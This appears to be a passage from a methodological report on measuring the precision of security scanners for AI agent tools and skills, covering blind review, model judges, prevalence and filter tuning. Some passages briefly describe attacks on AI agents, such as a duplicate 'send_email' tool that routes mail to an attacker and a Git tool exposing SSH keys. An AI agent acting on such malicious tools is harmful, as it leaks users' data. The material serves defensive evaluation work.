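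*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of MCP servers, follows several of these steps. The team sampled 42 findings from each of seven vulnerability classes, with no more than one finding per server. They shuffled the classes together to make the reviewer's standards less likely to drift, and published the written rules. Overall precision was 56%. The sample had the same number of findings from every class, so estimating precision for the scanner's full output would require weighting each class by how often it occurs. The study had only one reviewer, so it did not measure whether another reviewer would have reached the same verdicts.

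*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows how much a blind review can change. Dhuri tested whether a file of coding rules would reduce bugs in code written by four AI coding agents. His automated checkers made 31 findings: 11 in code written without the file, 6 with it and 14 with a neutral file of similar length. These raw counts suggest that the rules nearly halved the number of bugs.

Dhuri then read all 31 findings in a table that replaced the names of the agent, project and experimental condition with a random key. Every finding was false. Fourteen were harmless comparisons of payment identifiers. Eight were database queries that a checker mistook for injection risks, although the code inserted only fixed text from the program into the queries and passed every outside value separately. The apparent benefit of the rules disappeared because there were no real bugs in any condition.

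Dhuri judged none of the 31 findings correct, but the checkers' true precision could still be as high as 11% if the findings were independent (own calculation). It could be even higher because many findings came from the same small projects. Dhuri was the only reviewer, and he knew that all the findings came from his own checkers. The blinding prevented him from favoring one condition over another, but he could still have been too strict or too lenient overall.

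Blinding can also fail when the material itself reveals its source. Dhuri reviewed the agents' messages in the same way, and 21 of them mentioned the rules file. In a scanner comparison, a code comment that makes a particular scanner ignore a line could reveal which scanner produced a finding. Reviewers should mark such items so the evaluator can check whether removing them changes the result.

Without blinding, readers have to trust the reviewer to be impartial. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports 68 security advisories for MCP servers, all found by one scanner. The scanner's author verified all of them and acknowledges that confirmation bias is possible.

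### Measuring agreement and handling undecided cases

The share of findings on which two reviewers agree can be misleading when nearly all findings are false. Suppose each reviewer calls 5 of 100 findings true, but only 2 of those are the same. They agree on 94 findings, the 2 that both call true and the 92 that both call false, but they disagree on 6 of the 8 findings that at least one of them calls true.

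Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each marked five of 100 findings "true" at random, they would both say "true" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both say "false" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%. Observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.37 is poor. It would be sensible to improve the rubric on a separate batch of findings and then have reviewers label the sample again.

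Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that their reviewers agreed on 83.3% of judgments before discussion. They don't give kappa, so some of that agreement may be due to chance. They resolved disagreements much as in the procedure above, first by discussion and then by asking a third person.

Some findings cannot be decided, perhaps because a server depends on a private service or because nobody can tell what the developer intended. Forcing a verdict on these hides the uncertainty. *Same Name, Different Server* counts them as false, which gives a cautious estimate of precision. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems try to produce working exploits, lets its automated judge answer "unsure", which it did for 22 of 3,957 candidate exploits. With so few, how they are counted hardly matters. When there are many, the evaluator should calculate precision twice, counting them all as false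 and then all as true.

### Language models as judges

Reviewing thousands of findings by hand takes a lot of work, so some evaluators use a language model. In *We Benchmarked 10 Agent Security Scanners Across 42 Repos* (2026), the vendor Firmis tested its own product against other scanners. An AI model judged 4,168 findings as true, false or "partial", meaning ambiguous but not clearly false. Only three of the products in the results table produced any findings.

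| Scanner | True | False | Partial | Published precision | Precision without partials | Partials all false to all true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmis Deep | 93 | 18 | 28 | 66.9% | 83.8% | 67–87% |
| agent_audit | 8 | 9 | 17 | 23.5% | 47.1% | 24–74% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 2 | 89 | 6 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2–8% |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations. Firmis says it calculates precision as true findings divided by true plus false findings, leaving out the partial ones. But that formula gives 93/111, or 83.8%, for Firmis Deep. The published 66.9% is 93/139, which includes the partial findings in the denominator. The published figures for the other two scanners contain the same mistake.

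The mistake lowers Firmis's own score, so it doesn't look like an attempt to flatter the product, but it does make the product's lead over agent_audit look larger. Firmis Deep's precision is 2.8 times agent_audit's in the published figures and 1.8 times under the stated formula. Half of agent_audit's findings were partial, and if they were all true, its precision would be 74%. That is higher than the lowest plausible figure for Firmis Deep, so there is some doubt about which tool is more precise.

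The verdicts also conflict with the benchmark's own definition of a false positive. Firmis included six security tools, such as the database attack tool sqlmap, and says that flagging them as threats is a false positive. By that definition, precision on those six must be 0%, but the published figure is 12.5%, so the judge must have accepted at least one finding. That finding may have been correct, since an attack tool can also contain an ordinary vulnerability, but a written rubric should have specified in advance whether such findings count.

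The bigger problem is that an AI model also filtered the findings. Firmis's pattern rules alone produced 3,898 findings, with a precision of 2.6% according to the judge. A language model then reviewed them and kept 139. Both this model and the judge had access to the whole repository, so they were doing almost the same job. Firmis names neither model and reports no human check of the verdicts.

Two models may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data or miss the same kind of safety check. Suppose a scanner produces 1,000 raw findings, of which 100 are true. A filter keeps 90 of the true findings and 90 of the 900 false ones, so its real precision is 50%. The judge accepts 90% of true findings and 10% of false ones.

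If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, it accepts 81 of the 90 remaining true findings and 9 of the 90 false ones. The measured precision is then 90/180, which is the correct 50%. But if 60 of the judge's 90 mistakes are on false findings that the filter also let through, the judge accepts 141 of the 180, and the measured precision is 78%. The judge is just as accurate across the 1,000 raw findings, but the filter has removed most of the false findings that the judge would have rejected.

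There is good evidence that language models share errors, although it doesn't come from security scanners. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

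Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Adding a different kind of model may not solve the problem either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and language models tended to be wrong about the same items.

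Judges can be accurate when they have a known answer to compare a finding with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge decided whether a finding matched a known vulnerability. It agreed with two blinded human reviewers on 48 of 50 findings, and in the other two it rejected a correct match. It is harder to decide whether an unfamiliar finding is true, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

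A model judge needs the same blinding as a human judge. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), models audited a function with or without notes from a static-analysis tool, and the paper describes their deference to the notes as asymmetric. A judge that sees the scanner's explanation may therefore not give an independent opinion.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator can correct the measured precision if people check some of the judge's verdicts. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true findings it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of false findings it rejects.

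Suppose 400 of a scanner's 1,000 findings are true, so its precision is 40%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 accepts 360 of the 400 true findings. With a specificity of 0.8, it also accepts 120 of the 600 false ones. It accepts 480 in total, so the scanner's precision appears to be 48%.

In general, with P for the true precision, A for the apparent precision, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity,

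A = P × Se + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain P gives

A = P × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and solving for P gives the correction:

P = (A + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.28/0.7 = 40%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct estimates of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

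*CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write static-analysis checkers, measured the error rates of its AI judge. The judge, Claude Opus 5, decides which of the checkers' warnings are false alarms. Human reviewers assessed 200 of the same warnings without knowing the judge's verdicts or which model had written the checker. The judge accepted 144 of 149 true warnings and rejected 44 of 51 false ones, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 86% (percentages calculated here from the published counts).

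About three quarters of those warnings were true, and the judge rejected nearly as many true warnings as it accepted false ones. It therefore accepted 151 warnings in total, while the human reviewers accepted 149. But if the same judge graded a scanner whose precision was 10%, it would report 22% (own calculation). A judge that seems unbiased in one test can be badly biased in another, even if its error rates stay the same.

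To estimate those rates, the evaluator has people label a random sample of the judged findings, using the procedure described above. Suppose they label 80 findings true and 120 false. If the judge accepted 72 of the true findings and rejected 96 of the false ones, its sensitivity is 72/80 = 0.9 and its specificity is 96/120 = 0.8.

The labels must come from the same kind of findings that the evaluator wants to correct. In the earlier example, where the filter and the judge shared errors, the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 on the raw findings. Applying those rates to the filtered findings would raise the apparent precision from 78% to 85%, further from the true 50%. On the filtered findings, the judge rejected only 30 of the 90 false ones, a specificity of 0.33. Using that figure in the formula gives the correct 50%.

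Assuming that a judge has the same error rates on two scanners' findings can reverse a comparison between the scanners. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied judges that graded two language models' answers to exam questions. In one case, using the same error rates for both models made the better one appear clearly worse. He recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) separately for each system. When J is close to zero, the judge's verdicts contain almost no information, and the formula that corrects for the judge's errors divides by a very small and uncertain number.

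### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general method for combining a few human labels with many automated verdicts. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about how the automated system works. To estimate precision, the method starts with the share of findings that the judge accepted, then subtracts the amount by which the judge overestimated precision on the findings that people also labelled.

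In the example of 200 human-labelled findings, suppose the judge alone reviews 800 more from the same source and accepts 392, or 49%. On the original 200, the judge accepted 96, or 48%, while the reviewers accepted 80, or 40%. The judge's rate was eight percentage points too high there, so the corrected estimate is 49% − 8% = 41%.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the judge:

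estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share on the 800 − judge's share on the 200)

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if λ is 1, it equals the original method's estimate. The data determine the best value, which here is about 0.54. λ is higher when the judge is more accurate.

| Method | Estimated precision | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels only | 40.0% | ± 6.8 points |
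| Rogan–Gladen correction | 41.4% | ± 8.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 41.0% | ± 6.4 points |
| PPI++ | 40.5% | ± 5.4 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less certain here than the estimate from the human labels alone, even though it uses 800 more findings, because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence they provide about the scanner's precision. This fits the analysis in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes conditions under which prediction-powered methods are more precise. PPI++ has about the same margin of error as 320 human labels without a judge, so with the judge, reviewers can label about 120 fewer findings for the same precision.

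Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased when the human labels come from an older collection with a different share of true findings, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed. The prediction-powered estimate could be wrong in that case, because it assumes that the labelled findings are a fair sample of the ones being measured. For a new evaluation, labelling a fresh random sample and using PPI++ is safer. Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels.

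### Findings that are correct but harmless

The rubric should have separate questions for whether the scanner's claim is accurate and whether the behavior is a security problem. A finding can be accurate even if the behavior is harmless, like the "benign true positives" in ramimac.me's benchmark.

The AI agents that assigned the benchmark's labels didn't consistently separate these questions. They classed a skill for the Kraken cryptocurrency exchange as a false positive because its handling of access keys was normal for such a tool, but they classed a trading skill that also handled private keys as a benign true positive.

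Some differences between labels are legitimate. The agents classed the same trading skill as a false positive for another scanner, which had reported invisible characters that weren't there. Applying one label per skill to every scanner's findings would be a mistake.

Reviewers can usually decide whether a claim is accurate, but they may not know what behavior the developer intended. Huang and colleagues rank the evidence of that intent. A documented workspace folder, a launch setting or an existing check on file paths is strong evidence that a tool should stay within certain limits. A constant that names a storage folder is weaker evidence, and the tool's name is weaker still. They say they didn't measure how often their system infers these limits correctly.

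One of their examples is `git_init`, a tool in Anthropic's Git MCP server that could turn any folder the user could write to into a Git repository. If an attacker chose the folder with the user's SSH keys, other tools on the server could then read the keys. The user had selected a workspace, which was good evidence that repositories were meant to be created only there. The server's maintainers might have argued that the tool's purpose was to create them anywhere, but they removed it.

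Maintainers should have considerable say over what their software is for, but not the final word on whether an attack works or how serious it is. Li and Gao connected the code editor Cursor to two MCP servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. The language model chose one server's tool, but Cursor ran the other's. An attacker could use this to receive messages meant for a trusted server. Cursor's maintainers acknowledged the behavior but classified it as a functional issue. An evaluator would count this finding as true if the test is whether the maintainer confirmed the behavior, but false if the maintainer must have accepted it as a vulnerability.

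A broad permission may be deliberate, so whoever runs the agent should decide whether a configuration finding is true. If the evaluator can't ask them, the finding should go into a separate "depends on policy" group.

The report can then give two precision figures. Suppose 60 of 100 findings are accurate, but 25 of those describe intended behavior and another 5 may or may not be security problems, depending on policy. Precision is 60% if every accurate finding counts, but only 30% to 35% if just the security problems count. Someone improving the scanner's rules needs the first figure, while a team planning its review work needs the second.

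## What precision means when most code is safe

A scanner's measured precision applies only to the collection it was tested on, even if reviewers judge every finding correctly. Many test collections are about half malicious, while a marketplace may have one malicious skill in a thousand. A scanner with the same error rates in both places will have much lower precision in the marketplace, because benign skills, which can raise false alarms, far outnumber malicious ones there.

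### Calculating precision from prevalence

The invented scanner in the first section flagged 16 of 20 malicious skills and 12 of 80 benign ones, so its recall was 80%, its false positive rate 15% and its precision 57%. Suppose it scans 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. At the same rates, it catches 80 of the malicious skills but also flags 1,485 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its precision falls to 80 out of 1,565, or 5%.

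Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a cause to the probability of its effects, gives the general formula. Call the prevalence π, the recall R and the false positive rate F. A share πR of all items is malicious and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is benign and flagged. Precision is the malicious part of everything flagged:

P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The same formula is easier to interpret as odds:

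P / (1 − P) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

When a scanner flags an item, the flag multiplies the odds that the item is malicious by the scanner's recall divided by its false positive rate. Recall can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 80% can multiply the odds after a flag by 1.25 at most. Cutting the false positive rate from 15% to 1.5% multiplies them by ten.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that monitors computers for break-ins. It imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson thought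 most operators would already have lost faith in a system if half its alarms were false, citing research on alarms in places such as power stations and ships.

Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, applies the same reasoning to language models that look for vulnerabilities. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare attacks, but warns that both can be misleading if the test set contains too many positives.

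The right prevalence depends on what the scanner looks for. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 21 malicious skills among 25,187 on the registry skills.rest, or about one in 1,200 (own arithmetic). That is a minimum, because static analysis had narrowed the search to 814 suspicious skills. Vulnerabilities can be much more common. *Same Name, Different Server* estimates that about 7% of the MCP servers it scanned expose themselves to the network without authentication.

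### *The Devil Wears Markdown* at lower prevalence

Truong-Le and colleagues publish all the counts needed for this calculation. Half of their 400 malicious skills came from MalSkillBench and half from a collection by the security company Datadog. Of the 300 benign skills, 100 came from MalSkillBench and 200 were a random selection from VoltAgent's curated list, which the team did not check independently.

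The team chose the alert-count gates using the development set and froze them before testing the scanners on the 140 holdout skills.

They also tested their own system, which works in three stages:

1. It searches the skill with 58,674 rules and keeps any matches as evidence, without reaching a verdict.
2. An AI agent tries out the skill in a sandbox with harmless dummy data. The agent skips dangerous actions and records what it skipped, while monitoring software records processes, files and network traffic. Fixed rules turn these records into a risk score.
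3. A group of AI agents compares this evidence with the skill's stated purpose and gives a verdict. The system can refer a case to a person after three inconclusive rounds, but none of the 140 test skills needed this.

Without evidence from the first two stages, the agents caught 54 malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms. With only static findings, false alarms fell to three, but the agents caught 28 malicious skills. With only sandbox evidence, they caught 63 and raised five false alarms. With both, they caught 68 and again raised five false alarms.

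In the holdout, 57% of the skills were malicious. The last two columns below apply the formula to the published counts (own arithmetic).

| Scanner and gate | Malicious caught | Benign flagged | Precision in the test | At 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, 6 alerts | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 | 60% | 11% | 1.1% |
| YARA rules, 11 alerts | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 | 60% | 11% | 1.1% |
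| Cisco, 1 alert | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 | 69% | 16% | 1.6% |
| Cisco with language model, own verdict | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 | 63% | 12% | 1.3% |
| Full system, own verdict | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 93% | 53% | 9% |

The full system is far better than the others, but its 93% precision would fall to 53% if 10% of skills were malicious and to 9% if 1% were. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills with 1% malicious, it would catch 85 of the 100 malicious skills and wrongly flag 825 safe ones. At the prevalence measured on skills.rest, fewer than 1% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

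The gates may also be wrong for a marketplace. When 57% of skills are malicious, a gate can work well even if it flags a large share of the benign ones, because there are relatively few of them. Freezing the gate keeps the test fair, but a team that expects only 1% of skills to be malicious should choose its gate with that in mind.

### Whether the error rates carry over

The 53% and 9% figures depend on recall and the false positive rate staying the same outside the test. Both rates would stay the same if the marketplace differed from the test only in having more benign skills of the same kinds, but its skills may be of different kinds.

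Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how precision changes with the kind of benign sessions a detector examines. Their detectors examine records of an agent's tool calls instead of its code, but precision is calculated the same way. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

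Code scanners' false positive rates also vary between collections. Cisco's scanner, run with a language model, flagged 67% of the benign skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test but 37% (1,465 of 4,000) in Guo and colleagues' test. The two teams used different language models, so the choice of skills may explain only part of the difference.

Truong-Le and colleagues' system could have a higher or lower false positive rate in a marketplace than in the test. One of its five false alarms was a skill called research-lookup, which installs software by piping a downloaded script into a shell and sends an access key to the service that issued it. The sandbox score was below the threshold for malicious behavior, and the system described the installation command as benign in one of its findings, but the final verdict was still "malicious". A marketplace with fewer skills like this would probably trigger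 fewer false alarms. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since a few of the unchecked VoltAgent skills could be malicious.

Recall may change as well. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade their system, and marketplaces may already have removed the malware that is easiest to detect. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that ClawHub uses its own moderation system and VirusTotal. The malicious skills that remain are the ones these checks missed, and they may be harder for another scanner to detect than those in its test set. The 53% and 9% figures are therefore only the test result converted to other prevalences. Predicting the system's precision in a particular marketplace would require error rates measured there.

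### Comparing precision with a baseline

A scanner that flags code at random has, on average, a precision equal to the share of code that is insecure. A precision of 80% is therefore impressive if 5% of the code is insecure, but no better than random flagging if 80% is.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) had language models write Python programs, kept those that worked, and compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with independent security judgments. Depending on the benchmark, these judgments came from security tests, working exploits or a language-model judge. The programs were ordinary ones, not agent code. We calculated the numbers of flagged programs below from the paper's published percentages.

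| Benchmark and model that wrote the code | Programs flagged | Insecure among flagged (precision) | Insecure among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 6 of 102 | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 15 of 280 | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 12 of 347 | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 57 of 166 | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 189 of 211 | 47.6% | 45.5% |

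The two Qwen models had precision of 80% to 83%, no higher than the share of all programs that were insecure, so their high precision is no evidence that they do better than chance. They may still be somewhat better, but one flagged only six programs and the other only 15, which is too few to tell.

On BaxBench, the most frequent alert concerned servers that accept connections from any network address. The task required this setting, so the alert did little to distinguish exploitable programs from safe ones. On RiskyPy, the scanners found 94% of the insecure programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, but also flagged most of the secure ones.

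Lift is precision divided by prevalence, and it measures how many times more likely a flagged item is to be malicious than an item picked at random. Lift can't be compared fairly between collections with different prevalences. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, even a perfect scanner would have a lift of only 1.75, because 57% of the skills were malicious.

The ratio of recall to the false positive rate, R/F, doesn't have this problem. A ratio of 1 means the scanner's verdict carries no information. The ratio is 10.2 for Truong-Le and colleagues' full system, 1.7 for Cisco's default scanner and 1.1 for the YARA rules (own arithmetic).

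*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports an even weaker result. Cisco's MCP scanner, using YARA rules, flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of those in which none did, a ratio just below 1. The scanner read only the server's manifest (a file describing the server), so it couldn't detect anything that happened during a session.

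The share of unflagged items that are safe also needs to be compared with the share of all items that were safe before the scan. If 1% of skills are malicious, 99.8% of those that Truong-Le and colleagues' system passes would be benign (own arithmetic), compared with 99% before the scan. The system would still miss 15% of the malicious skills.

### What a small test can't rule out

Any precision measured on a sample is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. A good choice for percentages is the Wilson interval:

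(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Truong-Le and colleagues found five false alarms among 60 benign skills, which gives a false positive rate between 3.6% and 18.1%. With 85% recall, precision could then be from 34% to 72% at 10% prevalence, and from 4.5% to 19% at 1% prevalence (own calculations). These ranges don't include the uncertainty in recall, so the full ranges would be somewhat wider.

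If there were no false alarms at all, an upper limit on the false positive rate is more useful. With a true rate F, the chance of no false alarms among n independent benign items is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for F gives the one-sided 95% limit:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a scanner flags none of n benign servers, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. The scanner by Sun and colleagues flagged none of 130, so its limit is about 2.3%. The earlier figure of 2.8% for the same test is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

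If the scanner's false positive rate were 2.3%, its measured recall of 92% would give a precision of about 29% at 1% prevalence (own calculation). The benign test alone can't rule out a precision this low, but it is also consistent with a precision of 100%, so 29% is not an estimate of the scanner's precision.

Ruling out a precision below 50% at the same prevalence and recall would require scanning about 320 benign servers without a false alarm. Ruling out a precision below 90% would require about 2,900 (own calculations).

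A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling similar items. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* gives an interval of 0% to 1.4% for SkillFortify's false positive rate on generated benign items, but the same scanner flagged half the benign skills in another team's test. The interval was correct for skills generated by the same templates, but it did not estimate the rate for other people's skills.

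### Findings from the same repository

These formulas also assume that the items are independent, but findings from the same repository usually aren't. If a scanner analyzes a helper function incorrectly, it may raise the same false alarm for every tool that uses that function. Once a reviewer has judged the first of these findings, the others add little information.

Suppose reviewers judge 400 findings, ten from each of 40 repositories. If findings in the same repository always had the same verdict, there would really be only 40 observations. If the correlation between their verdicts is weaker, the effective number of findings is

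n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of findings, m is the number per repository, and ρ is the correlation within a repository. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 400 findings carry about as much information as 108 independent ones.

If 60% of the findings are true, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, not the 5 that the usual formula gives for 400 findings. Reviewing more findings from the same repositories would hardly reduce it, but using more repositories would.

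| Repositories | Findings from each | Total findings | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 119 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 182 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

The formula works best when every repository has a similar number of findings. In practice, one can have far more than the rest, like crewAI in Agent Audit's results. Resampling whole repositories, a form of the method called the bootstrap, handles this better:

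1. Randomly draw as many repositories as there are in the sample, allowing the same repository to come up more than once.
2. Take all the reviewed findings from each repository drawn, counting them twice if it came up twice.
3. Calculate precision.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

An evaluator comparing two scanners should calculate the difference in their precision within each resample, because a difficult repository may affect both. Abbasi and colleagues use this general approach, resampling 117 groups of related tasks instead of treating each session as independent.

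Repositories may be the wrong groups to resample if several come from one template or developer. In Guo and colleagues' collection of real malicious skills, for example, two accounts published 81% of the skills, so resampling by account would give a more realistic interval than resampling by skill. But the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few groups. It also fails when the sample contains no errors, because every resample will contain none either. In that case, the evaluator can use the one-sided limit above, with the number of independent groups as n.

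### Measuring precision in deployment

Teams that already use a scanner can measure its precision directly, without knowing the prevalence or the false positive rate. They need a random sample of its findings and a reliable way to judge them:

1. Choose a period during which the scanner's version, settings and gate stay the same.
2. Save every finding from that period, including those that users dismissed. Findings that developers turned into bug reports are a biased sample, because developers had already decided they were worth reporting.
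3. Draw a random sample and review it with the blind procedure in the previous section.
4. Calculate precision, with an interval that accounts for repeated findings from the same repository.

Sampling one finding per repository avoids most of the clustering, but the estimate must then weight each finding by the number of findings in its repository. Suppose 90 repositories have two findings each, all true, and ten repositories have 100 each, all false. Without weights, the sample gives a precision of 90%, but precision across all 1,180 findings is 15%.

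The 56% precision in *Same Name, Different Server* needs a similar correction because the sample had equally many findings from common and rare vulnerability classes. Precision was 71% for unauthenticated network exposure, the most common class, but 17% for command injection, which was much rarer. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged for it raises overall precision to about 68%, plus or minus roughly 8 points (own arithmetic). This figure applies to pairs of a server and a vulnerability class rather than to individual findings, because the published server counts don't show how many findings each class had.

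A sample drawn in proportion to the scanner's output would have had a margin of error of about 5 points for the same amount of reviewing (own calculation). But it would have included only about 18 command-injection findings, too few to measure that class well. Equal samples are better for deciding which rules to fix, while a proportional sample is better for estimating what share of the scanner's findings are true.

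Precision for each class can also correct estimates of how common a problem is. The scanner reported command injection in 1.06% of servers, but its precision for that class was 17%, which lowers the estimate to 0.18%. Counting vulnerabilities the scanner missed would raise the estimate.

In *MalTool* (2026), two researchers examined 200 randomly chosen real-world tools that a scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behavior. Assuming they would have recognized any malicious tool in the sample, the scanner's precision on real-world tools was probably below 1.5% (own calculation). *MalTool* acknowledges that some of the real-world tools might still be malicious.

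When a scanner has few findings, reviewers may be able to check them all instead of a sample. The MalSkills scanner flagged 620 skills in Wild-Skills-150K, a large collection from seven registries, and reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious, a precision of 65%. If the collection has 150,000 skills, as its name suggests, the false positive rate was only about 0.15%. At the 8.3% rate of Truong-Le and colleagues' system, MalSkills would have raised about 12,500 false alarms instead of 220 (own arithmetic).

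Field precision can change even if the scanner doesn't. If attackers upload hundreds of similar malicious skills in one week and the scanner detects them, most of its alarms that week may be real. Precision will fall again after the marketplace removes those skills. A published figure should include the dates of the sample, and teams should take a new sample after a major attack campaign or any change to the scanner.

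## How tuning filters on labelled findings inflates precision

Labelling a sample of findings gives a team an estimate of its scanner's precision and a list of the scanner's mistakes. Most teams will want to use that list to write filters. But once the labels have been used to write filters, the same labels can't give a fair estimate of the filtered scanner's precision.

### The tuning loop

The usual process has six steps:

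1. Run the scanner on a set of repositories.
2. Draw a random sample of the findings and label each one true or false.
3. Read the false findings and look for what they have in common.
4. Write filters that remove them, such as a rule that ignores test folders.
5. Scan the same repositories again.
6. Calculate precision from the existing labels of the findings that remain.

After step 2, the labels give a fair estimate of the original scanner's precision. They would also give a fair estimate for any filter that its developers finished before seeing these findings. The estimate stops being fair in step 4, when the findings the developers have read start to influence which filters they write.

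From then on, a false finding in the sample is more likely to disappear than a similar one outside it, because somebody has read it and tried to remove it. A true finding in the sample is more likely to survive, because the developers will notice if a filter removes it. The findings that remain in step 6 are no longer a fair sample of what the filtered scanner reports, so the precision estimate would be too high even if every label were correct.

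### A worked example

Suppose a team labels 200 findings, and 60 are true. It writes filters that remove 110 of the false findings and 4 of the true ones. It then labels 200 new findings from other repositories, of which 60 are again true, and applies the same filters unchanged. The filters now remove only 63 false findings and 6 true ones.

| Findings | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
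| Either set, before filtering | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Set used for tuning, after filtering | 56 | 30 | 65% |
| Fresh set, after filtering | 54 | 77 | 41% |

The filters raised precision on fresh findings from 30% to 41%. The published figure of 65% is 24 percentage points higher because it was measured on the same findings used to tune the filters. A user who relies on it will expect 35 false findings in every 100 but will get about 59.

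The filters removed 79% of the false findings that the team had read, but only 45% of the fresh ones. Such a gap can appear even if every filter seemed sensible. One filter might recognize a common library function that makes strings safe, and work about as well on new code. Another might ignore a file called `legacy_shell.py`, which caused 15 false findings in one of the labelled repositories but doesn't exist in any other. Both count as improvements on the tuning set.

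Repeating the loop usually widens the gap. If the team reads the remaining 30 false findings and removes 20 of them, precision on the tuning set rises to 56 out of 66, or 85%. But those findings are the unusual cases that the first filters didn't cover, so filters written for them will probably match little in other code.

### Choosing the best of several versions

A team can inflate a filter's measured precision without reading any of the findings. Suppose it makes 20 equally good versions of the filter, and 60% of the findings that each version keeps are true. The team measures each version on 100 independent findings and publishes the best score.

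If 20 versions of a filter each have a true precision of 60%, chance will still make some score higher than others on a sample of 100 labelled findings. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 60% + 1.87 × 4.9 points = 69%. On new findings, the version with that score would average 60%.

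The effect grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of findings (own calculations).

| Versions tried | Expected best score, 100 findings each | Expected best score, 400 findings each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 66% | 63% |
| 20 | 69% | 65% |
| 100 | 72% | 66% |

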